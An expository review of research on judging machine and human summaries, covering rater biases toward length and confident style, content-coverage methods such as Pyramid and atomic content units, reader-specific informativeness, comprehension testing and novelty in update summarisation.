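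The table shows some of the estimated strengths, multiplied by 100. There are 37 factors and their strengths add up to 100, so the average is 2.70.

| Factor | Reddit posts | News |
|---|---|---|
| Same purpose as the source | 7.42 | 7.50 |
| Clear and unambiguous | 5.91 | 5.49 |
| Same style as the source | 4.99 | 8.73 |
| No invented facts | 3.77 | 2.96 |
| Longest quarter (in characters) | 3.35 | 8.75 |
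| Shortest quarter (in characters) | 1.39 | 0.53 |
| Three or more invented facts | 0.67 | 0.63 |

In the model for news, a summary in the longest quarter beats one in the shortest quarter 94% of the time, and a summary with no invented facts beats one with three or more 82% of the time. For Reddit posts, the figures are 71% and 85%. Length was much more strongly associated with winning for news than for Reddit posts, and Hu and colleagues suggest that raters of news summaries valued the extra detail.

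These strengths are correlations, so a factor that went together with winning may not have caused it. For example, short summaries tended to cover little of the source, so length would look important even if raters cared only about coverage. GPT-4's errors also add noise. In a manual check, it was right about invented facts 89% of the time and about relevance to the main point 83% of the time.

### How confident writing hides errors

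*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) separates style from other factors by varying it deliberately. The researchers asked language models to summarise news articles, write product descriptions and explain how to do things, and had them answer normally, cautiously, assertively, in simple language or in complex language. Crowd workers who did not see these style instructions marked the errors in 1,500 responses, and the researchers themselves checked 300 of those responses.

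The table shows the percentage of responses in which each group found a factual error, leaving out responses that refused the request.

| Style | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 |
| Simple language | 5.1 | 25.0 |
| Complex language | 4.4 | 18.6 |

The crowd missed most errors in every style except the cautious one. It reported errors in cautious responses at more than half the researchers' rate, but in assertive ones at less than a tenth of that rate. Complex language made little difference to the number of errors the crowd reported.

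The researchers' error rates are uncertain because they checked only about 60 responses in each style, so the gap between 12.5% and 24.6% could be due to chance. They also knew what they were testing for and could easily have recognised the styles. But even if cautious and assertive responses contained equally many errors, the crowd should have reported similar rates for both. Instead, it reported three times as many errors in the cautious responses.

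Other workers scored the responses for overall quality, and their scores correlated with assertiveness ratings at 0.68. Cautious responses scored worst, but not only because of their tone. The instruction to be cautious also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and users have good reason to dislike refusals.

In an earlier experiment with 900 responses, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less. If workers missed as many errors there as they did later, the small effect of factual errors does not show that they cared little about facts, because they could not penalise errors they had not noticed.

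Workers also let their general impression affect their judgement of errors. Hosking and colleagues included some responses that models had written for a different request. Workers correctly marked these as irrelevant but also reported more factual errors in them, even though being irrelevant doesn't make a response less accurate.

Checking a response for errors also affected the overall score workers then gave it. Their scores reflected the errors more closely than those of workers who had rated only overall quality. A study that asks about single qualities and overall preference in the same session may therefore get a different overall answer from one that asks only for a preference.

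### When people preferred the machine's summaries

Overall preferences changed many researchers' view of summarisation when *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared GPT-3 with two older systems. The older systems were trained on existing news summaries, while GPT-3 received only an instruction to summarise the article in one or three sentences. For each of 100 CNN and 100 BBC articles, three crowd workers chose the best and worst summaries. Goyal and colleagues deliberately did not define quality, and asked workers to choose what they would like to see when browsing the web.

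By majority vote, GPT-3's summary was among the best for 58% of the CNN articles and 57% of the BBC articles, compared with 36% and 30% for the next-best systems. Yet on standard test collections, GPT-3 scored more than seven points lower than the leading older system on one common form of ROUGE. The reference summaries for CNN, for example, were the bullet points published with the articles, and readers preferred a different kind of summary.

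Individual raters agreed with each other much less than these totals suggest. The three raters unanimously chose GPT-3 for fewer than 30% of the articles. For more than 60%, at least one rater chose the runner-up as best or joint best.

*Can Large Language Model Summarizers Adapt to Diverse Scientific Communication Goals?* (Fonseca and Cohen, 2024) reports a seemingly even stronger preference for machine summaries. Two graduate students in language technology judged summaries of 30 research papers and preferred a machine summary in 83% of cases. Random choices would have produced a figure of 67%, because each paper had one summary from a human peer review and two from language models, GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama 2.

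Human summaries received 11 of the 65 votes for best summary, about half as many as expected by chance. This is probably a real preference for the machine summaries, but a weaker one than their 83% share suggests. When the students chose the worst summary, human summaries received 36% of the votes, close to the one-third expected by chance. The students hardly agreed about which summary was best, with a kappa of 0.06.

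Fonseca and Cohen matched the summaries for length, so length cannot explain the result. The students most often gave coverage as their reason for choosing the best summary. But they had read only the paper's abstract, so they could not tell whether a summary included something important from the rest of the paper. The human reviewers also used more of their own wording, which may have made their summaries look less complete next to the abstract.

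### Rating summaries without the article

If raters mostly respond to how a summary reads, they should score it similarly whether or not they have seen the source. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, tested this with 12 systems' summaries of 100 news articles. Crowd workers scored how much they liked the summaries without seeing the articles, and how well the summaries covered the important information when they could see the articles. The systems' average scores on the two measures had a correlation of 0.93.

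Raters' personal tastes seem to have influenced their scores both with and without the article. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues looked at four raters who had each scored about 20 examples, and found an average correlation of 0.40 between a rater's own scores with and without the article. When everyone had the article, the correlation between different raters' scores for the same summaries was only 0.19. The sample is small, and some raters may have remembered their earlier scores.

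Both sets of system averages also rose with the average length of a system's summaries, with correlations of 0.83 for ratings made without the article and 0.88 for ratings made with it. The longer summaries also contained more, so these correlations don't necessarily mean that raters mistook length for content. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues had broken human-written reference summaries into single facts and measured what share of them appeared in each system's summaries. Their published averages for the 12 systems give a correlation of about 0.76 between this share and length.

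Their finding that raters' scores were almost unrelated to the content measure needs the same caution. For that comparison, they used a version of the measure that penalises summaries longer than the reference, with the penalty set to remove the measure's link with length. A rater who liked longer summaries because they contained more facts would therefore seem to be ignoring content.

Goyal and colleagues found only a weak relation between length and preference. For CNN, GPT-3's summaries averaged nine words longer than those of the best older system, but raters did not favour them much more when the gap was larger. The correlations were 0.17 for CNN and 0.02 for the BBC. These figures cannot rule out an effect of length, because if being slightly longer were enough to win most votes, a larger gap would change little. Hosking and colleagues found that raters preferred longer responses only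 up to the point where repetition became a problem.

### When the task is loosely defined

Raters have more room for personal taste when nobody tells them what the summary is for. In their 2023 workshop paper *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune argue that human feedback is not always a gold standard when the task is not clearly defined. They worked with six trained evaluators who had judged summaries for at least six months.

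The evaluators first chose the best of five summaries for each of 500 documents, and their agreement averaged a kappa of 0.59. For another 500 documents, they used a new interface that let them highlight words, and they ranked as many of the best summaries as they wanted. Agreement on the top choice fell to 0.46, then rose to 0.52 over the last 100 documents as they got used to the interface.

Gooding and colleagues changed the interface and the task together and did not test different definitions, so their study does not show how much a clearer definition would have helped. It does show that experienced evaluators can agree noticeably less after a change unrelated to the quality of the summaries. They also agreed less on documents where they had changed their top choice more often, so recording these changes could help identify close decisions, which can't be seen from the final preference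 alone.

The evaluators' comments were less informative than their behaviour. All six called the highlighting tool useful, but one never highlighted a word. Gooding and colleagues suspect that the evaluators may have praised it to please their employer. Explanations of preferences, like those Fonseca and Cohen collected, could also be unreliable, though the reason may be that people don't know what influenced them.

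### Newer models and newer tests

In a study with much newer models, raters preferred human summaries, reversing the earlier preference for machine summaries. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three other models. The sources included Chinese literature, science papers, groups of news articles, recorded talks and European Union laws. Three crowd workers scored each summary on four qualities and ranked all six summaries of each source by overall quality.

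Raters ranked the human summaries above each model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons. The human summaries scored higher for informativeness and faithfulness to the source, while summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude scored higher for coherence. The human summaries were also shorter relative to their sources, so a preference for longer summaries cannot explain why they ranked higher.

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues argue that earlier studies favoured machine summaries because an overall question mixes fluency with information. Their own results only partly support this, because their workers preferred the human summaries on the overall question too. But scoring informativeness and faithfulness as well may have made those qualities count for more in the workers' overall ranking, as checking for errors did in Hosking and colleagues' experiment. The sources and the human summaries also differed from those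 in earlier studies. Researchers could test the explanation by asking a second group only for an overall ranking of the same summaries.

Recent experiments have examined style more closely in AI judges than in people. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models summarise 200 science articles from the *Guardian* and four judges compare the results. The longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs. When the summaries had to keep to a fixed length, the slightly longer one won 57%. Controlling length can therefore remove much of its advantage, but this result doesn't show whether the judges favoured length itself or the extra information in longer summaries.

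People may not share these tastes. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared plain prose with text in Markdown, a format for headings, lists and bold type. Two people chose the Markdown version in 57% of 60 judgements, while four of five AI judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often. With so few human judgements, the 57% could reflect no preference or a moderate preference for Markdown.

AI judges disagree on whether human or machine summaries are better. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) found that AI judges preferred machine summaries, especially when these shared little wording with the human ones. But in the study by Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, the five models also served as judges and ranked the human summaries higher in 70% to 95% of comparisons.

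### Preference as the goal or as a proxy

All these preferences may measure what matters in a summary. People write summaries for readers, and if readers consistently choose one kind, a developer has little reason to insist on another. Goyal and colleagues' raters were choosing what they would like to read on the web, and a low ROUGE score does not make that choice wrong. Most of the strongest factors in Hu and colleagues' analysis, such as clarity and keeping the purpose of the source, are also qualities a good summary should have.

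On the other reading, a preference is only a proxy for quality, and style can inflate it. Readers use a summary because they have not read the source, so they often cannot tell what is missing or wrong. Hosking and colleagues found support for this reading in the case of factual errors, which a confident tone made crowd workers less likely to report. Developers who train models on such preferences may therefore reward a confident tone.

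Raters' preferences are better evidence of some qualities than of others. If an intended reader finds a summary clear and pleasant to read, that is good evidence that it is, but the same reader's choice is weak evidence that the summary is accurate or complete. The evidence on length doesn't settle whether raters reward information or length itself, because longer summaries usually contain more information.

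Researchers could learn more by changing a summary's style while keeping its facts the same, for example by adding words without adding information or by making the tone more confident. If raters then preferred the new version, style would be responsible. But the preference could still be justified if the new version were easier to understand, which researchers could check with a comprehension test. When texts already exist, researchers can at least match them for length, though matched texts can still differ in content. *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) asked 99 people to choose between human and AI explanations matched in this way.

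Another test would be to tell raters about errors and omissions in the summary they chose. Raters who keep their choice care less about those faults than about the summary's other qualities. If many switch, their first preference was a poor guide to what they wanted. Some might switch only because a researcher seems to expect it, so the researchers should also point out trivial faults in other preferred summaries and count how many raters switch.

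## Judging informativeness

Researchers who ask which of two summaries is more informative may mean which one contains more of the source's important content (coverage), which one's content more closely matches a reference summary written by someone else, or which one better meets a particular reader's needs (usefulness).

Suppose the source is a report on a new blood pressure drug, and raters choose between these summaries:

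- A: "The drug lowered systolic pressure by 9 mmHg more than placebo. Potassium rose in 4% of patients, so check it after two weeks."
- B: "The drug lowers blood pressure. It can make you dizzy when you stand up, and you will need a blood test after two weeks."

A physician deciding whether to prescribe the drug should choose summary A, which gives the size of the effect and the risk to monitor. A patient about to take it should choose summary B, which describes what they may feel and what they will have to do. Both choices are correct, but a study that pooled the votes would record a tie and poor agreement. If the raters compared A and B with a reference summary instead, the winner would depend on whether the reference's author was writing for physicians or patients.

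### Replacing an impression with a checklist

Raters find it hard to say how much important content a summary has, because they must decide what is important and then look for it. The Pyramid method, introduced in 2004, splits the job into steps. As *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020) describes it, researchers break several reference summaries of the same source into "content units", weight each unit by the number of references that mention it, and check which units a system's summary conveys. Units are defined by meaning, so "2 people passed away" and "two persons died" count as the same unit, an example given by Zopf (2018) in *Estimating Summary Quality with Pairwise Preferences*.

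Suppose four people summarise reports of a ferry accident. All four mention that the ferry sank (weight 4), three mention that two people died (weight 3), and one mentions the captain's age (weight 1). A system's summary with the sinking and the deaths has a total weight of 7, while one with the sinking and the captain's age has a total of 5. The original Pyramid score divides this total by the highest total possible with the same number of facts, so the summaries score 7/7 = 1 and 5/7 ≈ 0.71. Both contain two facts, but more people thought the first summary's facts were worth mentioning.

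The Pyramid method takes a lot of work. According to Zopf, writers for a 2005 government evaluation needed five hours per reference summary, or 20 hours for a topic with four references. People must then extract content units from the references and check every summary against them. They also make mistakes, and Zopf found identical sentences with different units in the 2008 TAC data.

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues developed a simpler version, the content measure mentioned in the previous section. Its Atomic Content Units are short facts from a single reference summary, about 11 for each CNN or Daily Mail article. Crowd workers who had passed a qualification test decided whether each fact appeared in a system's summary. The score is the share of facts present, so a summary with 5 of 11 facts scores 0.45. None of the 12 systems tested on CNN and Daily Mail articles averaged more than 0.45.

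The workers agreed well about which facts were present, with an alpha of 0.75. When workers from the same pool instead rated how well a summary covered the article's important information, on a scale of 1 to 5, their alpha was 0.22. Much of the difference comes from giving the workers less to decide. The researchers had written all the units, and the people who wrote the reference summaries had already chosen what was important. The high agreement shows that people can reliably find a given fact in a summary, but not that they would agree on which facts belong there.

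The list of facts is partly a matter of judgement. *QAPyramid* (2024) objects that units have no systematic definition, so people differ in how much content they put in each one. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues accept that a practical definition may be impossible, but argue that the comparison is still fair because every system faces the same list. However, the same list can still favour one system, depending on how the researcher splits the reference into units. Suppose one summary conveys only the first sentence of a two-sentence reference, and another conveys only the second. If the researcher splits each sentence into two units, the summaries tie at 0.50. If the researcher instead splits the first sentence into four, the first summary wins by 0.67 to 0.33. Splitting a sentence more finely gives it more weight, even though all units are weighted equally. With a single reference, researchers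 also cannot use the Pyramid method's weights, so a minor detail such as the captain's age would count as much as the sinking.

Language models can now write summary content units. In *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation* (2024), three people rated model-written units about as highly as human-written ones for clarity and accuracy, but the human-written units worked better for scoring individual summaries of short texts. The paper suggests that its ratings may have missed some quality of a good unit, so raters can overestimate how well even a checklist of units works.

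### Two questions, opposite winners

The previous section described workers' ratings with and without the article. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues also compared these ratings with two measures based on the reference summary. One was workers' ratings of how similar a summary's content was to the reference, and the other was the share of the reference's facts that the summary included. The table shows the results for four systems from 2022 or earlier and for the reference summaries themselves.

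| Summaries | Liking, no article (1–5) | Coverage of article (1–5) | Similarity to reference (1–5) | Share of reference facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 2.74 | 0.27 |
| BART | 3.58 | 3.52 | 2.93 | 0.37 |
| BRIO | 3.51 | 3.49 | 3.07 | 0.43 |
| T0 | 3.33 | 3.24 | 2.84 | 0.30 |
| Reference | 2.85 | 2.94 | – | – |

Workers rated GPT-3's summaries highest for coverage of the article, but the summaries ranked last on both comparisons with the reference. Length cannot explain why workers thought GPT-3's summaries covered the article better even though they contained fewer of the reference's facts, because they were as long as BART's on average. A likelier reason is that BRIO and BART, unlike GPT-3, had learned from existing reference summaries which facts to include.

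Workers gave the reference summaries the lowest score for coverage, although these summaries are the standard for the other two measures. The low score may be justified, since the bullet-point reference summaries were short. But the coverage scores are not a dependable standard either, because they correlated so closely with how much workers liked a summary. A low share of reference facts therefore shows that a summary differs from the reference, but researchers need other evidence to tell whether it is worse.

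The question raters are asked also determines which automatic metrics seem to work. Across the 12 systems in the main comparison, the simplest form of ROUGE had a Kendall's tau of 0.84 with workers' ratings of similarity to the reference, but −0.21 with their ratings of coverage. QAEval, which checks whether a summary answers questions based on the reference, had taus of −0.08 and 0.52 respectively. Twelve systems are too few for precise figures, but the reversal is large. A developer who validated a metric on one kind of "informativeness" could be badly misled by using it to measure the other.

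### Choosing between sentences

Zopf avoided reference summaries by collecting pairwise preferences, asking raters which of two sentences from the source contained more important information. For example, most people would prefer a sentence saying who won a presidential election to one saying that Congress certified the result.

The method has three steps:

1. A person judges 200 random pairs of sentences from the source articles. Each choice also counts in part for similar sentences, so that if a sentence is 0.7 similar to the winner, it gets 0.7 of a win over the loser.
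2. The Bradley–Terry model turns the wins into an importance score for every sentence.
3. A program finds the source sentence most similar to each sentence in a summary and averages their importance scores, giving longer sentences more weight and repeated content less.

Judging the pairs took just under an hour per topic, and the resulting scores can be used to evaluate any later summary of the same articles. Zopf tested the method on eight topics from two government evaluations, where assessors had already scored the content of many summaries. Among pairs of summaries with different scores, the method picked the one that assessors had scored higher 67.3% of the time in the 2004 data and 68.8% in the 2009 data. Guessing would give 50%. The best versions of ROUGE reached 65.1% and 67.4%, and the Pyramid method, available only for 2009, reached 71.5%.

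A lead of one or two points over ROUGE could be due to chance with only eight topics. The saving in labour is more convincing, since an hour of simple choices did about as well as a metric that depends on some 20 hours of expert writing. But Zopf does not report whether different people would have made the same choices. The method also assumes that information can be important regardless of who is reading. That may be reasonable for news about an election, but it cannot explain why the physician and the patient should choose different summaries.

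### Readers with their own questions

In *Information Satisfaction*, Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026) asked the intended readers to judge informativeness. They recruited 20 volunteers through professional networks, including researchers, nurses and undergraduates, in fields such as medicine, computer science and materials science. Each volunteer described their expertise and their reason for using the tool, then asked up to eight questions they wanted answered for their own work.

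For each question, a program found ten relevant abstracts in a catalogue of research papers. Two language models, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.1, each wrote two summaries of these abstracts, one with the reader's profile and one without. The reader compared the four summaries in two pairs, then compared the winners in a final. Readers were told to consider whether a summary answered their question, not its style or accuracy. They could answer "neither" if both summaries failed to meet their needs, and then there was no final.

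The volunteers asked 140 questions, which makes 420 planned comparisons. Readers answered "neither" 24 times in the first round, so at least 13 finals never took place. In the 93 first-round matches between the two models, DeepSeek won 73%.

The effect of personalisation was less clear. A personalised summary won 79 of the 125 finals with a winner, but some of those finals were between two personalised summaries. Cachola and colleagues therefore also analysed the 248 comparisons between a personalised summary and one that was not, allowing for the round and for which model wrote each summary. They estimated that if DeepSeek wrote both summaries in such a final, the personalised one would win 65% of the time, with a 95% interval from 50% to 77% (odds of 1.86 to 1, interval 1.01 to 3.42).

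This is weak evidence for personalisation. The interval barely excludes an even contest, and the study had only 19 readers. With so few, the usual method of allowing for repeated judgements by the same person tends to make intervals too narrow. The simplest test is the first-round matches between two summaries by the same model. The personalised summary won 51 of these 89 matches, which could easily be chance. The choice of model clearly mattered more to readers than personalisation did. By the study's estimates, a personalised Llama summary would lose to a generic DeepSeek one more often than not.

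Cachola and colleagues then checked whether automatic metrics could predict the readers' choices, and none did much better than chance. Alpha ranged from −0.03 to 0.17 for traditional metrics, from −0.15 to 0.16 for the small judge model Prometheus-7B, and from −0.18 to 0.05 for Llama-3.3-70B, although both judges received the reader's profile. Two new metrics, designed to measure whether a summary contained what the individual reader needed, had negative alphas with both judges.

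The study's handling of ties may explain some of these low figures. Readers rarely answered "neither", which meant that both summaries were inadequate. A metric's result was counted as "neither" when its two scores were close, even if both were excellent. The judges gave whole-number scores from 1 to 5, so ties were probably common. Suppose readers answer "neither" 10% of the time, and a judge ties 70% of the time regardless of the reader's answer. Even if the judge picks the reader's favourite every time they both make a choice, its alpha is exactly 0. If its choices are unrelated to the reader's, alpha is about −0.20. A negative alpha therefore does not show that a judge scored the wrong summaries higher. Reporting how often each judge tied would make the results easier to interpret.

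No reference summaries existed for the readers' own questions, so Cachola and colleagues used the titles of the ten papers as references for ROUGE and similar metrics. This put the metrics at a disadvantage, because a good answer to a nurse's question need not resemble a list of titles. Both judge models were also well behind the best models of 2026, so newer ones might do better.

Another part of the study, which used existing summaries of scientific papers, gives stronger reason to distrust these two judges. When the researchers added as many as five sentences from unrelated papers to a summary, both judges' average informativeness scores tended to rise with each addition. The rank correlation between the number of added sentences and the score was 0.85 for Llama and 0.75 for Prometheus. The judges seem to have given higher scores for more information, whether or not it was relevant.

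Each comparison had only one rater, so the study cannot measure inter-rater agreement. Cachola and colleagues argue that agreement would be the wrong test because readers with different needs should disagree. That is true of the physician and the patient, but without some measure of consistency, there is no way to tell a real need from a passing preference, or to know how well a perfect metric could have done. The researchers could have shown readers some of the same pairs again a week later, or asked two nurses with the same question to judge the same summaries.

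### Do readers learn more from the summaries they prefer?

A reader may find a summary useful and still misunderstand it. Plain-language summaries, which explain research to people without training in the field, are well suited to studying this problem because researchers can test what readers have understood.

In *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 150 crowd workers read summaries of 50 biomedical abstracts. Each abstract had one human-written summary and six that GPT-4 wrote from different instructions. Workers answered three multiple-choice questions about the study's purpose, methods and results. They also rated the summary, including how well it captured the abstract's content. After the summary disappeared from the screen, they wrote down what they remembered.

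Workers gave the human and GPT-4 summaries similar ratings on nearly every criterion, including informativeness, but answered significantly more questions correctly after reading the human ones. Guo and colleagues conclude that people understood the human summaries better. In their discussion, they also say that people remembered more from the human summaries, but they found no significant difference in recall.

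The ratings had some value. Among the more careful workers, those who rated a summary one standard deviation higher for informativeness scored about four percentage points higher on the questions. Of ten automatic metrics, only QAEval significantly predicted the workers' scores.

Several features of the test could have favoured the human summaries. Workers could see the summary while they answered the questions, so the test measured how well they could find and interpret information. This is easier in a shorter text, and the human summaries were the shortest. Another language model, Llama 3, wrote the questions. If it worked from the human summaries rather than the abstracts, the questions would suit people who had read those summaries. The main comparison also included workers who had failed the attention check or rushed through the task. After Guo and colleagues excluded these workers and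 the slowest ones, only 459 of 1,346 responses remained.

People were also poor judges of their own expertise. Workers who called themselves experts on a topic answered the fewest questions correctly and tended to spend less time on the task. They are unlikely to have been experts, because the study excluded anyone with medical training or graduate-level biology courses. Self-reported expertise may also be unreliable in other studies that use it to classify readers, such as Kou, Chen and Zhang's, which found that novices preferred the shorter summaries of programming advice.

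*Know Your Audience* (August, Lo and colleagues, 2024) studied how summaries should differ for readers with different backgrounds. In each of three experiments, about 200 crowd workers read summaries of popular research papers. The summaries came in versions for a high school student, a college graduate and a researcher. A science writer wrote the two simpler versions in the first experiment, and language models wrote them in the others. The version for researchers used sentences from the paper.

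In the first experiment, readers who had never heard of the topic rated the simplest version 1.5 points easier than the researcher's version on a five-point scale. They also agreed more strongly, by half a point, that it contained valuable information, although it conveyed only 48% of the facts in the researcher's version. A rater using a checklist of those facts would have judged the simplest version much less informative.

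The third experiment was meant to provide both. GPT-3.5 rewrote the researcher's version one sentence at a time, with instructions to explain details instead of removing them. The simplest version now kept 98% of the facts but was about twice as long as the original. For readers new to the topic, its advantage in ease of reading shrank to 0.4 points.

More knowledgeable readers rated all the versions about equally but read them differently. August and colleagues had divided each summary into five sections that readers had to click to open, which revealed skipping that a preference question would have missed. In the first two experiments, the readers most familiar with a topic opened 0.7 to 0.9 fewer sections of the simplest version than of the researcher's version. Readers as a whole most often skipped the section on the study's limitations.

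However, the result for knowledgeable readers rests on doubtful data. In the first experiment, only 26 of the 597 responses came from readers in the most familiar group. In the second, which had looser entry requirements, readers chose the highest level of familiarity, "I have written research papers on this topic", in 54 of 573 responses. It is hard to believe that so many crowd workers had published on the topics they were given. August and colleagues also asked readers how confident they were in their understanding but did not test it. Simple language can make people overconfident, so the high ratings from newcomers do not prove that they learned more.

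Many studies still rely on readers' opinions. In *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025) compared 18 ChatGPT summaries with 18 human ones for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. Evaluators who did not know which summaries were ChatGPT's preferred them for submission by 64% to 36%. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers with a scientific or technical background favoured a model's simplified version over the original for understanding in 73 of 92 judgements. These results show which text seemed clearer or more suitable, and the readers may well have been right, but neither figure measures what they understood.

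A recent trial at the University Hospital of Split in Croatia tested summaries on their intended readers. Between October 2025 and February 2026, 133 women with breast cancer that had not spread to other parts of the body read summaries of two Cochrane reviews, one about exercise during treatment and one about psychological support. Half received the original Cochrane summaries and half received summaries written by ChatGPT-4o, without knowing which. According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *Effectiveness of Original vs. AI-Generated Plain Language Summaries of Systematic Reviews*, the patients took a five-question test on the benefits, the risks and the quality of the evidence. They also rated how clear the summaries were, how much they trusted them and how strongly they intended to follow the advice.

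The researchers found no significant overall difference between the groups in understanding, trust, clarity or intention. Tests they added after seeing the results suggested that the two kinds of summary were equivalent on these measures. But the effect on understanding differed between the two topics, and two reviews are too few to show how ChatGPT would do on others. The trial is better evidence of how patients respond to a summary about their own illness, while Guo and colleagues' study covers many more texts, although with an older model. Together the studies suggest that human summaries have no general advantage in comprehension, and that any advantage depends on the texts, the model and the questions.

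Personalised summaries may improve readers' understanding as well as their ratings. In *ReLay*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) found that 50 people without medical training understood more from summaries that a language model adapted to them than from fixed summaries written by experts, and rated the adapted ones higher. This fits the readers' preference in Cachola and colleagues' study. But the participants could also interact with the model, which may have helped them regardless of personalisation. Chan and colleagues warn that personalised summaries can reinforce readers' biases and introduce false statements.

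The people who write a comprehension test decide what counts as informative when they choose the questions. Questions about a study's methods would favour the physician's summary of the blood pressure drug, while questions about side effects would favour the patient's. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking intended readers beforehand what they want to know and basing the questions on their answers. They should also give the test to people who have read no summary, since some will guess correctly or already know the answers.

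None of these studies shows whether readers would choose the summary that teaches them more. Guo and colleagues' workers each saw only one version of a summary, so they never chose between two. The same person cannot fairly take the test after each of two summaries, because reading the first would help with the second test. Researchers could instead have one group of intended readers choose between the summaries, and randomly assign each person in a second group to read one summary and take the test.

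## Judging novelty

A summary can be novel in at least four senses. It can use wording that does not appear in the source, or give information that the source does not contain. It can tell its readers something they did not know. Or it can report a contribution that is new to a field, such as a method nobody had tried.

Suppose a research paper contains this passage: "Sodium is cheaper than lithium, but sodium batteries wear out quickly. The new battery kept 90% of its capacity after 5,000 charges, which no earlier sodium battery has done." Raters compare two summaries:

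- A: "The new battery kept 90% of its capacity after 5,000 charges, which no earlier sodium battery has done. It goes on sale next year."
- B: "Making batteries from sodium saves money compared with lithium. The drawback is that they don't last."

The paper does not mention a sale date.

| Meaning of "novel" | More novel summary |
|---|---|
| Wording absent from the source | B |
| Information absent from the source | A |
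| New to a battery engineer | A |
| New to someone who heard about the record and the launch on the radio | B |
| New to the field | A |

If a researcher asks only "which is more novel?" and the votes split evenly, the raters may have interpreted the question differently and all answered correctly. A clear majority for A would be just as hard to interpret, because some raters could have chosen it for the scientific record and others for the sale date, which may be false.

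### Counting new wording

Researchers can measure new wording without raters. A program lists every sequence of a fixed number of consecutive words in the summary, for example three, and calculates the share that does not occur in the source. If the source has "The minister resigned after a stormy meeting" and the summary has "The minister quit after a stormy meeting", three of the summary's five sequences are new, or 60%, although the summary adds no information. A false summary, "The minister returned after a stormy meeting", also scores 60%.

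Fabbri and colleagues compared the share of new wording in SummEval's summaries with ratings by summarisation researchers. At the system level, this share had a Kendall's tau of −0.57 with consistency, meaning that in nearly four out of five pairs of systems, the one with more new wording had the lower consistency score. New wording had little relation to coherence (0.03) or relevance (−0.13).

A likely reason is that some of the systems copied sentences from the article, which are unlikely to contradict it, while others wrote their own and made more mistakes. The systems date from 2017 to 2019, and current models may make fewer errors when they reword a text. Neither the researchers nor the crowd workers rated novelty itself, so the correlation does not show whether people would have called these summaries novel.

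Raters can find added information by comparing the summary with its source. They would normally mark the sale date in summary A as an unsupported addition, so this kind of novelty counts as a fault in most studies.

### A reader with a known history

Whether information is new to a reader depends on what that reader already knows, which researchers usually have to guess. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) avoided this problem in its "update" task by specifying what the reader had already read. It piloted the task at the Document Understanding Conference in 2007 and made it a main task at the Text Analysis Conference (TAC) the next year.

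NIST's *TAC 2008 Update Summary Task* (2008) gives the instructions for the people who wrote the model summaries. They were to imagine an educated American adult who follows a news story and dislikes articles that repeat information. Each topic had 20 articles, divided into an earlier and a later set of ten. The writers first summarised the earlier set in 100 words without looking at the later one. They then summarised the later set, highlighting new information and any corrections, for a reader who had read all ten earlier articles. They were not to use specialised knowledge to draw conclusions that were not obvious from the articles.

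The competing systems had the same task. According to Dang and Owczarzak's *Overview of the TAC 2008 Update Summarization Task* (2008), it covered 48 topics, with four model summaries to compare against. Teams submitted 71 sets of summaries, and assessors judged 57 of them for readability, content and overall responsiveness, which is how well a summary meets the request for information. Novelty had no separate score and counted mainly through content, which, as NIST's *TAC 2008 Summarization Track* (2008) explains, assessors judged with a procedure based on the Pyramid method.

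Suppose the earlier articles report that a ferry sank, and the later ones report that the death toll has risen to five and that police have arrested the captain. All four model summaries mention the new toll (weight 4), three mention the arrest (weight 3), and none repeats the sinking. Under the original Pyramid score, a summary with the toll and the arrest gets 7/7 = 1. A summary with the toll and the sinking gets 4/7, or about 0.57, because the old fact takes the place of a new one and adds no weight.

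A trivial new fact that none of the four writers mentioned would also receive no credit. A low content score therefore does not show whether a system repeated old news or picked unimportant new details. To distinguish the two, assessors would have to mark which facts the earlier articles contained.

A novice who had read those articles could do this marking. A journalist who covers the story might do it worse, because they could treat a fact as old after reading it elsewhere. The fixed reading history makes judgements easier to check. But real readers forget some articles and hear news from other sources, so a summary that suits the imagined reader may still bore or confuse them.

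### Summaries of what a paper contributes

Readers of a scientific paper often want to know what it adds to its field. In *What's New?*, Hayashi, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) developed software that writes two summaries of each paper, one of its contributions and one of its context. Three active researchers with graduate degrees in technical fields compared these with a single machine-written abstract for each of 100 papers, half of them from a COVID-19 collection. They preferred the two summaries 79% of the time, with individual averages between 74% and 85%.

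Raters chose the version they thought would be more helpful for reviewing the paper, so the 79% measures usefulness for that task and is weak evidence about novelty. Length could also explain part of the preference. The software could write up to 200 tokens (words or parts of words) for each half of the split version, and the same limit seems to have applied to the whole abstract. In an example that Hayashi and colleagues published, the abstract is mostly background and stops before any results. A comparison with the paper's own abstract, or with a machine-written one of the same total length as the split version, would have been fairer.

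To train the software, Hayashi and colleagues labelled 3,341 sentences from 400 abstracts as either contribution or context. The trained software classified new sentences correctly 86.3% of the time. Phrases such as "we introduce" make the task fairly easy, and a careful novice could probably do much of it. But the labels show only what a paper presents as new, and an overlooked earlier study may have done the same thing.

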